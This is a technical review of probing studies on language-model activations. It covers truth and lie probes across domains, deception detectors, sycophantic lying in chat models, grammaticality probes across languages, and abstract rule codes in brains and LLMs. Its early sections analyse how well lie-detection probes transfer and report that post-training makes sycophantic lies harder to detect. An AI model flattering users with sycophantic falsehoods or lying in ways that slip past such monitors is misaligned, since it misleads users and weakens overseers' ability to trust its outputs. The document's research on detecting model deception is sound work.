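| Training data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.983 |
| One other dataset | 0.732 |
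| All five other datasets | 0.850 |

Under the Gaussian model, the probe captures about 49% of the class separation when trained on five other datasets, up from about 29% when trained on one. So these kinds of lie probably have something in common that is easier to find with more varied training data, though some of the gain may just come from having more examples. The probe still misses about half of the separation.

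### What remains after erasure

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by deleting parts of the activations. They trained a joint probe, removed its direction and trained another on what was left. Repeating this produced five orthogonal directions that worked well in every domain. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They then removed these directions, along with others shared by some of the domains, and trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes were still accurate on their own domains but mostly near chance on the others.

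The five general directions are evidence against the two-number example in its simplest form. In that example, the only direction at right angles to (1, 1) is (1, −1), which classifies statements correctly in domain A and backwards in domain B, so there can't be a second general direction. But a single shared axis can't explain the five directions either, because removing it would leave nothing to find. Each real probe must have captured only part of the difference between true and false statements, so the result does not show five separate representations of truth.

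The specific directions are also hard to interpret, because the procedure deletes whatever transfers and then finds that what remains does not transfer. In the example, after (1, 1) is deleted, a probe trained on A learns (1, −1). That direction classifies A with 98% accuracy, but it is a by-product of the deletion and matches neither domain's original code.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could use for one type of truth, then retrained probes on the other types. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, while the other types remained almost perfectly decodable. This shows that their codes are not identical to the erased one, but they could still be very similar. Suppose two coding directions have a cosine of 0.9 and each domain has a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. If a researcher deletes the first direction, a new probe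 in the second domain still gets 98.5% right and has an AUROC of 0.999, although 81% of that domain's squared separation lay along the deleted direction.

Transfer after erasure is more informative. After the researchers erased one type of truth, a probe trained on another type still worked in some domains and failed completely in others. Which domains failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. The best explanation is probably a set of overlapping codes, since neither one shared code nor ten unrelated codes can easily explain this pattern. The amount of overlap is uncertain because deleting one direction changes the angles between the remaining codes. The researchers also fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to their results, in which the largest subspaces were shared by three to six domains. This model sums only non-negative contributions, so it cannot represent a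 code that is reversed between domains.

### A cosine that nearly measures transfer itself

The covariance-weighted cosine that predicted transfer so well in Ying's data (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine) is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on domains A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain B. Ying and colleagues say that the geometry of the probes explains the pattern of transfer, and that a theoretical account of the tight relationship would be an interesting direction for future work.

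Much of that account follows from the formula for the weighted cosine. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore the Pearson correlation between the scores of the probe trained on another domain and those of the probe trained on the test domain.

If the home probe is nearly perfect, its scores are close to a restatement of the true labels. A visiting probe whose scores correlate with them must then separate the classes, which is also what AUROC measures. Suppose that the two classes are the same size, the visiting probe's scores are Gaussian within each class, and the home probe's scores depend only on the label. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then

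AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

| Correlation between scores (r) | AUROC of the visiting probe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

These five points lie almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² above 0.99, even though the formula is curved. So we should expect a value close to the reported 0.98 whenever the home probes are very good, whatever the model's truth codes look like. Ying's home probes all had an AUROC above 0.95. The researchers' simulations also fit this explanation, since the weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of at least 0.957 for all five data distributions they tried.

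The home probe doesn't have to be perfect. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and unrelated noise in the two probes' scores, every correlation shrinks by about 5%, so the relationship stays linear. The relationship is weaker when the home probe is weak, because the two probes' scores can then correlate through variation that has nothing to do with truth.

Al Zami and colleagues tested the weighted cosine on their deception detectors. It again predicted transfer better than the ordinary cosine, but its R² was only 0.67, against 0.41 for the ordinary cosine. They point out that when the target probe is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine is close to the detector's effect size. Unequal class sizes may partly explain the lower fit. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67 when half the answers are lies, but 0.41 when only 6.5% are, as in one of their datasets. Pairs that transfer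 equally well would therefore have quite different weighted cosines.

The weighted cosine also cannot predict whether a probe will transfer to an unlabeled domain. Computing it requires a second probe trained on that domain, and anyone with enough labels to train one could test the original probe directly.

For most pairs of Ying's domains, the ordinary cosine between the probes' weights was near zero, even where the probes transferred almost perfectly. A probe's weights can differ greatly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, with almost no effect on its scores. Low cosines between weights, like those in Azizian's study, are therefore poor evidence that a model has separate codes.

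### Steering and the effect of post-training

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect a model's answers by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they divided the model's probability for the correct answer by its probability for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average (multiplying the ratio by about 1.05), and a general direction lowered it by 0.07 (multiplying the ratio by about 0.93). These effects are small, and interpreting them would require a baseline of random directions of the same length.

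The researchers suggest that the general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones", and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. The same is true in the two-number example, where steering along (1, 1) shifts A's code but also B's, which may have an unhelpful effect. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the ratio even more than the general one did. The test also favoured the specific directions, since many of them came from datasets of facts and the test questions were factual. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model uses the general direction, but showing that it doesn't would require questions from several domains.

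Pandey's evidence for shared use comes from attention heads, the components that move information between words. In 12 models, many of the heads that responded most to a user's wrong claim also responded most to false statements. But when Pandey silenced these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The shared heads therefore help the model resist a user's wrong claims, but either the model doesn't need them to judge facts or other heads can take over.

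Post-training also seems to make sycophantic lying more distinct from the ordinary types of truth. Probes trained on four of those types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Under the Gaussian model, this means the probes captured about half as much class separation after post-training in the 70B model and about a third as much in the 8B model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, however, the reduction in alignment appeared only with much stronger regularisation of the probes, so it may partly depend on how researchers train them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the change in geometry causes sycophancy or merely accompanies it.

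### Asking the model whether a statement is true

In most of these experiments, the model reads or writes a statement without being asked whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between a question such as "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer". At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained probes on arithmetic and tested them on facts about cities.

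A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, already transferred well to facts without any question, with a mean AUROC of 0.96. With the question this rose to 1.0. The change was larger for sums with two operations, where transfer went from weak to 0.96. So whether arithmetic and factual truth appear to have a common code depends partly on the prompt. (Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that a probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle in a chat format.)

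The effect seems to need both the question and the word "Answer", which suggests that it arises when the model is about to give a verdict. When the researchers kept "Answer" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or a meaningless phrase, transfer was much the same as for bare statements. Keeping the question and dropping "Answer" left the truth directions for facts close to those for bare statements. In Gemma models, the benefit appeared in different transfers, mainly from counting problems to simple facts.

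The probe may therefore be detecting the answer the model is about to give. "Yes" is the right answer to both a true statement about Paris and a correct sum, so a direction for "yes" would transfer between the two even if the model evaluated them differently. Poulis and colleagues found closely aligned directions whether they asked for "yes or no" or "true or false", so the probe probably isn't detecting one specific word, but it could still be detecting a general intention to answer affirmatively. Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would distinguish that intention from a representation of truth, because the right answer to a true statement would then be "no".

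Asking for a verdict did not help much with harder problems. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five, even the home probe reached only 0.82 on bare statements, and a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. On problems with three arithmetic operations, the home probe reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked for a verdict, so there was little signal for a probe trained on other problems to detect.

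Lu (2026), *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models answered maths problems and questions about actors, then judged whether their own answers were right. These judgements were usually correct, so Lu selected the cases where they were not, such as wrong answers that the model confidently judged right or correct answers that it judged wrong.

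Without using the model's judgements, Lu took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then used that vector to score the conflicting answers in the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87.

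Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred as expected in all eight combinations, scoring 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored 0.17 to 0.44, so it also tracked the model's judgement when that judgement was wrong. These conflicts come from a selected set of confident judgements, and a probe can still predict correctness well on ordinary answers, where the model's judgement is usually right. But a truth probe would be most useful in these conflicts, because the model is confidently wrong.

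## Grammaticality probes tested in languages they were not trained on

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language, even if it is odd or unlikely. A probe trained to detect grammaticality in English that still works in Chinese can't be relying on English words. But ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable in every language, and language models learn to predict how probable text is. A probe that detects improbable text could therefore transfer between languages too.

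### From English to six other languages

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 English sentences from newspaper articles and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. The probe's input was the activations at the last token, usually a full stop. They compared the probe with the model's average log-probability per token for the sentence.

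The table gives AUROCs for the strongest and weakest of the four models they tested in other languages.

| Test language | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
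| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Across the four models, the probe had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Many of the margins are small, and the study does not report ceilings from probes trained on the six languages themselves.

The test sets also differ in ways unrelated to language. Swedish has the best scores, which could be because it is close to English or because its ungrammatical sentences resemble the probe's training data. *ScandEval* (2023), which introduced the Swedish set, reports making these sentences by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words, and the probe was trained on nearly the same corruptions.

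The Russian result looks unreliable, because probability does worse than chance there in all four models. *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the test set, found that a similar score from a Russian model did predict acceptability. It also reports that 71.8% of the sentences are acceptable, whereas Wang and colleagues list 57.6%. The set's creators keep the labels of about 2,800 sentences private, and about 68% of those are acceptable. The lower figure may come from counting every private sentence as ungrammatical, which would reduce the acceptable share to 57.7%. This could also explain the scores below chance, because nearly two-thirds of the private sentences came from translation and paraphrasing models, compared with about a sixth of the rest, and such models tend to write probable text.

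Probes trained on the non-English sets and tested in the other languages did poorly in Llama-3.2-1B, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the training text. But the type of data used to train the probes may matter as much. The Swedish probe, which was also trained on corrupted sentences, nearly matched the English one on Dutch (0.58 against 0.59), Italian (0.59 for both) and Chinese (0.56 against 0.57), but did clearly worse than it on Russian and Japanese.

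### Why probability is harder to remove than a template

A model trained on mostly grammatical text assigns low probability to grammatical errors. Researchers can't remove this link by rewriting the dataset, as they could if every lie prompt contained the phrase "fiction game". The link also holds in every language, so testing a probe in a new language can't separate grammatical errors from low probability.

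*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how likely anyone is to express a sentence's message from whether they make an error in doing so. A sentence's probability depends on both, and they can conflict. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

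Suppose that speakers make an error with probability ε and that there are K possible errors. In a simple version of their model, a grammatical sentence and the same sentence with one error have probabilities in the ratio

P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical) ≈ K / ε

In a matched pair, the probability of the message cancels. With ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the grammatical sentence is then 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, a difference of 9.2 in log-probability, so it scores higher in every matched pair. But if the log-probabilities of messages have a standard deviation of 26, the AUROC for unrelated sentences is only 0.60. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in English data. The grammatical sentence had the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs, but none of five probability scores, including one that corrects for word frequency, had an AUROC above 0.75 on unmatched sentences.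 The average log-probability was one of the two best scores, so it was a reasonable baseline for Wang and colleagues to choose.

Matched pairs therefore control for plausibility, but they leave grammaticality and probability tied together. Unmatched sentences loosen that tie and let plausibility back in. The two studies make several comparisons to get around this:

- **Beating probability.** A probe that only read off the average log-probability could not do better than it. In English, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.09 and 0.47. In matched Dutch pairs, however, probability beat the probe in all four models, for example by 84% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's advantage in Dutch thus seems to come from ignoring the message. In Chinese pairs the probe won.
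- **Plausibility.** Some English pairs differ only in how sensible they are, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Here Wang and colleagues' probe did substantially worse than probability, as a probe for grammar should.
- **Reversing the link.** *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that learned probability from these would rank ordinary test sentences backwards. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models.

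A probe that detects a single unexpected word might pass all three tests. A sentence made of common words can be probable overall and still contain one word that doesn't fit, like "itself" in "The cats licked itself". *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that surprise has many causes, so it can't identify ungrammaticality by itself. The best evidence that the probe doesn't just detect surprise comes from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences whose verbs have the wrong kind of subject or object. Both classes contain something surprising, yet accuracy was on average only 1.1 points lower than on sensible sentences. The ungrammatical sentences still contain an extra surprise, so this result doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the probe detects surprise.

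Word frequency is another concern in Wang and colleagues' training data. They drew the inserted words with equal probability from the whole vocabulary, where most words are rare, so about a third of the bad sentences contain extra rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) provides sentence pairs that show the same grammatical contrasts in words from chosen frequency ranges. A researcher could use these to test for a frequency effect by training a probe on grammatical sentences with rare words and ungrammatical ones with common words, then checking whether it still works.

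All of these controls except the comparison with log-probability used English. A probe might respond to grammar in English while the part of it that transfers to Hebrew responds to how surprising the text is. Repeating the controls in the test languages would show whether this happens.

### Fewer successes across languages than within them

The second study, published in July 2026, used a stricter test of transfer. Its probe is the coding direction for grammaticality in the model's final layer. The researchers tested 25 models in English, then added German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese for the five with the strongest results.

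They fitted each probe 100 times, on different random samples of 1,600 sentences, and fitted a matching set of probes to shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if its average accuracy was at least five percentage points higher than that of the shuffled-label probes and the difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Probes trained on other grammatical rules in the same language often succeeded, and nearly always did in the Llama models on Russian. English-trained probes succeeded less often in all five models, slightly less in the two Llama models but drastically less in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Probes transferred between some pairs of languages but not others, and which pairs worked depended on the model.

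They point out that Llama's developers deliberately trained it on many languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3's developers did the same.

### Searching many layers and language pairs

Six languages give 30 ordered pairs. Suppose nothing transfers between any of them, and a researcher tests every pair in a 32-layer model at a 5% false positive rate.

| How the researcher picks the layer | Expected false successes among 30 pairs |
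|---|---|
| Fixes one layer in advance | 1.5 |
| Reports the best layer on the test sentences, if layers err independently | 24 |
| The same, if the 32 layers behave like five independent ones | 7 |
| Picks the best layer on other sentences, then runs one test | 1.5 |

The second row follows from the chance that at least one of 32 independent tests succeeds, which is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The third row is more realistic because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their tests are not independent.

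Choosing the layer on separate data keeps lucky scores from inflating the test accuracy. With 400 test sentences, half of them grammatical, the accuracy of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best of 32 independent layers would score about 55% by chance. The same layer would average 50% on fresh sentences.

The remaining 1.5 false successes come from testing 30 pairs. The July study corrects for this with the Holm method. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/30, or 0.0017, the next smallest below 0.05/29, and so on. This keeps the chance of one or more false successes to at most 5%.

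Wang and colleagues chose the layer on held-out English sentences, and the July study always used the final one, so neither study picked layers by their performance in the new languages. The effect of choosing a layer on the test data varies a lot. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing among 12 layers this way raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in models of brain-wave recordings. The best layer's score was too high by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 cases, correcting the score reversed the conclusion about whether that layer beat the model's output layer.

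A correction for multiple tests also depends on each p-value being correct. The 100 runs in the July study share their test sentences and draw on the same pool of training sentences, so they are not independent. With that many runs, a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant even if it would vanish on new sentences, so the five-point minimum is probably the more important safeguard.

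Results from different language pairs aren't independent. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, steered a multilingual model with grammaticality directions from 17 languages to test whether a direction helped less in languages more distant from its own. Across the 272 ordered pairs, it seemed to (p = 0.0006). But each language appears in 32 of those pairs, so one unusual language can affect many results. When Rahbar treated the 17 languages as the independent units, the trend was no longer significant (p = 0.155).

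### What partial transfer says about a common code

Rahbar also trained a probe for subject–verb agreement in each of the 17 languages. Transfer was worse between more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66). A code shared by similar languages could explain this, but so could poor probes. The probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, which are four of the five most distant languages, performed at or below chance even in their own languages. Without these four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, though dropping them also narrows the range of distances, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. Rahbar concludes that these data don't show how much of the pattern is due to distance and how much to probe quality.

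The July study has a milder form of this problem. Successful probes trained and tested in the same non-English language averaged only 61.4% accuracy, which leaves little room for a partial loss. Under the simple Gaussian model, if this same-language ceiling is 61.4% and shuffled probes score 50%, a probe trained in another language needs a cosine of at least 0.43 with the tested language's own probe direction to reach 55%, the threshold for success. If the ceiling is 57%, it needs 0.71. A pair of languages with a cosine of 0.6 would therefore pass with the higher ceiling but fail with the lower one. Some of the differences between language pairs could come from the ceilings alone.

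The choice of layer may also hide a common code. Wang and colleagues' probes worked best in the middle layers, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The final layer prepares the next word, which has to be in a particular language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that later layers encode which language the text is in. OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B might therefore have a common code in their middle layers that is hard to read from the final one.

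The successful transfers are good evidence that some models, particularly Llama, have a readout of grammaticality that works in several languages. They don't show how much of each language's representation of grammaticality lies along that readout's direction. Erasing the English direction and retraining a Russian probe, as in the truth experiments, would help measure this.

### Numbers in prose and in arithmetic

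Transfer can also depend on how varied the training text is. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read whole numbers from 0 to 999 from a model's activations. Earlier work had found that models represent numbers with regular waves, so the probes fit a set of sine waves to the activations and pick the number that matches best. The researchers tested the probes on numbers the probes had not been trained on.

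In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural language also worked on short arithmetic prompts. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked on other arithmetic prompts but failed on natural language. Noise alone can't explain this failure, because if the model used the same code for both, the arithmetic probes should have worked on natural language at least as well as the natural-language probes did.

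The arithmetic probe may instead have relied on the format of its prompts, which training on more varied text prevents. The two kinds of text also overlap. About 84% of the natural-language collection comes from datasets of maths and numerical reasoning problems, so training on it may already cover much of what arithmetic requires. The probe trained on natural language reads numbers in both contexts, so the arithmetic probe's failure on natural language doesn't show that the model has two number codes.

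Probes trained on more varied text don't always transfer better. Wang and colleagues also trained probes on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs generated from templates. These probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the corrupted newspaper and book sentences, whereas probes trained on the corrupted sentences reached only 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. The corrupted sentences are probably just an easier test, since up to five words may be missing or out of place.

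## Hidden task rules in the hippocampus and in language models

Languages differ in vocabulary, word order and many other ways, so when a grammaticality probe fails in a new language, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. A factorial experiment is easier to interpret because it combines every value of one variable with every value of the others. Researchers can train a decoder on some of these combinations and test it on the rest. Neuroscientists have used this design to study how the brain encodes which of two sets of rules is in force, when nothing an animal sees or hears indicates which set applies.

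### A rule with no sensory marker

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that had learned a reversal task. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four abstract images. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct response reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them.

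The table gives an example of rules with this structure.

| Image | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | release, drink | hold, no drink |
| B | release, no drink | hold, drink |
| C | hold, drink | release, drink |
| D | hold, no drink | release, no drink |

(Neuroscientists call the hidden variable "context", but "rule" avoids confusion with the contexts of a transfer test.)

The same images, responses and rewards occur under both rules, so none of them reveals the rule by itself. The only thing rule 1 trials have in common is that other rule 1 trials usually come before and after them. A coloured frame marked the rule on 10% of trials, but the researchers excluded those trials from their analyses.

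After a rule switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong, then did better than chance on the remaining images the first time each one appeared. In these studies, "inference" means that the animal learns from one image that the rule has changed and applies the new rule to the others, instead of relearning the correct response to each image separately.

### Two layouts of four points

This kind of inference would be easy if a single code for the rule worked for every image. An example with only images A and B shows what such a code looks like. Two images and two rules give four conditions, and the average activity in each condition is a point in space. Here are two ways to arrange the four points.

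| Condition | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| A, rule 2 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| B, rule 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| B, rule 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The tetrahedron represents a random arrangement. If each condition evokes a random pattern across many neurons, the patterns will all be about equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron.

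In both layouts, the first number is −1 under rule 1 and 1 under rule 2, so a decoder trained on all four conditions can use that number to identify the rule. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the decoder gets 97.7% of new trials right in either layout.

The decoder can also be trained only on image A and tested on image B. In the square, the coding direction for A is (2, 0, 0). The two B conditions score −2 and 2, which puts them on the correct sides of the threshold, and accuracy is again 97.7%. In the tetrahedron, the coding direction is (2, 0, −2). Both B conditions score exactly 0, which is the threshold, so the decoder's accuracy is at chance.

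Bernardi and colleagues use three measures to describe such differences:

- **Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP)** is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the ways of choosing them.
- The **parallelism score** is the average cosine between a variable's coding directions, here the direction for image A and the one for image B.
- **Shattering dimensionality** is the average accuracy of ordinary decoders over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups.

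Four conditions can be split in three ways: by rule, by image, or into the two pairs of opposite corners of the square. In the tetrahedron, a decoder can learn all three splits. In the square, the two pairs of opposite corners have the same mean, so a decoder based on class means is at chance on the third split. The table also includes a bent square, whose third coordinates are half those of the tetrahedron.

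| Layout | Ordinary decoding of the rule | CCGP | Parallelism score | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 97.7% | 97.7% | 1 | 82% |
| Bent square | 97.7% | 91% | 0.6 | 93% |
| Tetrahedron | 97.7% | 50% | 0 | 97.7% |

Unlike ordinary decoding, CCGP can distinguish these layouts. The bent square also shows that a network can be fairly good at both generalizing to new conditions and separating conditions in arbitrary ways.

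A high parallelism score does not guarantee a high CCGP. If both B points in the square move 1.5 units along the rule axis, the coding directions stay parallel and the score is still 1. But one B point has now crossed the threshold learned from A, so CCGP falls to 58%. This is the same offset problem as in the first worked example.

### Eight conditions and 35 splits

The full task has eight conditions, because each of the four images appears under both rules. There are 35 ways to split them into two groups of four. Three of these splits correspond to the rule, the response and the reward, and most of the rest have no obvious meaning.

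To compute the CCGP of a split, the researchers left out one condition from each side, trained a decoder on the other six, and tested it on the two left out. There are 16 ways to choose those two. For the parallelism score, they matched each condition on one side with a condition on the other, computed the four coding directions, and averaged the cosines between them. The score is the highest average across the 24 possible matchings. Choosing the highest tends to raise the score even for random data, so they compared it with scores from shuffled data.

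CCGP needs a different baseline. An accuracy of 60% over thousands of trials would look highly significant, but those trials come from only eight conditions, and some randomly positioned conditions will fall on the correct side of the threshold by chance. Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a *geometric null*. They moved the eight average patterns to random positions with the same overall spread and randomly rotated the noise around each one. They repeated this many times to measure how much CCGP varies between random layouts. They call a variable "abstract" only if its CCGP differs significantly from this null.

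The geometric null covers random layouts, but other layouts can also lack a general code for the rule. Suppose a network encodes the image perfectly and the rule not at all. In 12 of the 16 tests, the two held-out conditions have different images, for example A under rule 1 and C under rule 2. The decoder has seen C only under rule 1 and A only under rule 2, so it learns to infer the rule from the image and gets both test conditions wrong. In the other four tests, the held-out conditions have the same image, and the decoder is right half the time. The average CCGP is 12.5%, far below the null's average of 50%. A strong code for the image can therefore lower the rule's CCGP, and a score near 50% does not necessarily mean the layout is random.

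The researchers also applied the measures to a small artificial network, trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Ordinary decoders could learn all 35 splits of the digits almost perfectly. Only the two splits the network had been trained to report had a CCGP significantly different from the null.

### Monkeys and patients

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex (dorsolateral and anterior cingulate). Just before the neurons could respond to a new image, all three regions encoded the rule and the previous trial's reward in an abstract format. The hippocampus also encoded the previous response, but not in an abstract format.

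After the image appeared, decoders could still identify the rule from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP fell to chance. The neurons may have been mixing the rule with the image to choose a response, as the researchers suggest, but the strong image code that emerges could also have lowered CCGP. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image and 0.88 to 0.89 after it. Both ranges were higher than in simulations of a perfectly regular layout with the same CCGP, so the real layouts were more like the bent square than the flat one.

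The researchers then compared trials on which the monkeys responded correctly with trials on which they made mistakes. The CCGP of the rule was significantly lower on errors in all three regions, while the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant. However, the decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain, and the drops in the two prefrontal regions were almost the same size for both measures (0.069 and 0.065 for CCGP, 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding). The drop in CCGP was noticeably larger only in the hippocampus, at 0.107 compared with 0.069 for decoding, and even there the uncertainty is too great to say that the two measures differ. These results therefore don't establish that performance depends on the geometry and not merely on the information.

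Bernardi and colleagues limit what they conclude about behaviour from CCGP. The conditions left out are new only to the decoder, since the monkeys had seen all of them many times. A monkey could also infer the rule without an abstract code by memorising a large table of possible trial sequences.

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, found a closer link with behaviour in people. They recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 volunteers with epilepsy, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The volunteers already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Of the regions studied, which included the amygdala and medial frontal cortex, only the hippocampus encoded several task variables in an abstract format at once, and only after the volunteers had learned to make inferences.

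Some patients learned the task by trial and error and others from verbal instructions, but the resulting geometry was similar. That makes it less likely that the geometry comes from one particular way of learning. The experiment can't show whether the geometry makes inference possible or whether both result from understanding the task.

### The same task as text

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the reversal task into text. Each line of the prompt contains one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", a response (left or right) and an outcome ($25 or $5). The model must predict the response to the newest word. Every 15 to 32 lines, the rule changes and the correct response to all four words reverses. Completed lines always show the correct response, whatever the model predicted, so the model can detect a rule change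 when a line contradicts earlier ones.

Each of 11 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, completed 30 sessions. The first word after a switch reveals the new rule. A session counted as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the next word that had not yet appeared under that rule. In a session with 12 switches, this requires at least 10 correct answers, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% would pass only about a quarter of the time. Some sessions labelled as lacking inference may therefore contain a fair amount of it, though most of them probably contain little, since accuracy on these trials averaged only 45% in the original models.

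Zeng and Wang measured the CCGP of the rule in two ways. In the first, they trained a decoder on two of the words and tested it on the other two. In the second, they used the eight conditions, as in the monkey experiment.

| Analysis | When | Sessions with inference | Sessions without inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across words | Before the new word | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Across words | After the new word | 0.85 | 0.75 |
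| Eight conditions | Before the new word | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Eight conditions | After the new word | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The across-words analysis is the better test of whether the code for the rule transfers between words. Each word appears under both rules in the training data, so the decoder can't use the word as a clue. After the new word, CCGP was 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in those without. The average cosine between coding directions was 0.50 and 0.41, or angles of about 60 and 66 degrees. Both were higher in the sessions with inference, but even there the coding directions were far from parallel.

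The low scores in the last row probably come partly from the problem with strong image codes described above. Decoders identified the word almost perfectly once it had appeared. In the lower layers, where the rule is harder to decode, the eight-condition CCGP of the original models was only 0.29. A random layout would average 0.5, so the decoder was probably relying on the words, which were misleading.

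### A transferable code without inference

Before the new word appears, CCGP is close to 0.90 even in the sessions without inference. Taken at face value, this means a model can encode the rule in a form that works across conditions and still fail to apply it to the next word. Zeng and Wang suggest that the model already has the information and that inference depends on organising it more regularly.

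But the 0.90 may not measure transfer. Bernardi and colleagues labelled the period before an image by the previous trial, whose reward and response the neurons still encoded. Zeng and Wang seem to have labelled it by the coming trial, judging by how poorly their decoders distinguished the words during this period even though the previous word is in the prompt. If so, the model had no information about which condition was coming. The conditions left out would then be no different from the ones used in training, and CCGP would measure little more than ordinary decoding accuracy on new trials.

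The across-words results support the same conclusion. Before the new word, CCGP in sessions with inference was slightly higher than ordinary decoding accuracy (0.82 compared with 0.79). Bernardi and colleagues note that ordinary decoding accuracy should always be at least as high as CCGP. CCGP could be higher if the conditions were effectively the same and its decoder had more training examples.

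The score of 0.75 after the new word is safer evidence, because by that point the model has read a word that the decoder was not trained on. The score is well above chance, so a code that transfers between words does seem to exist in sessions without inference.

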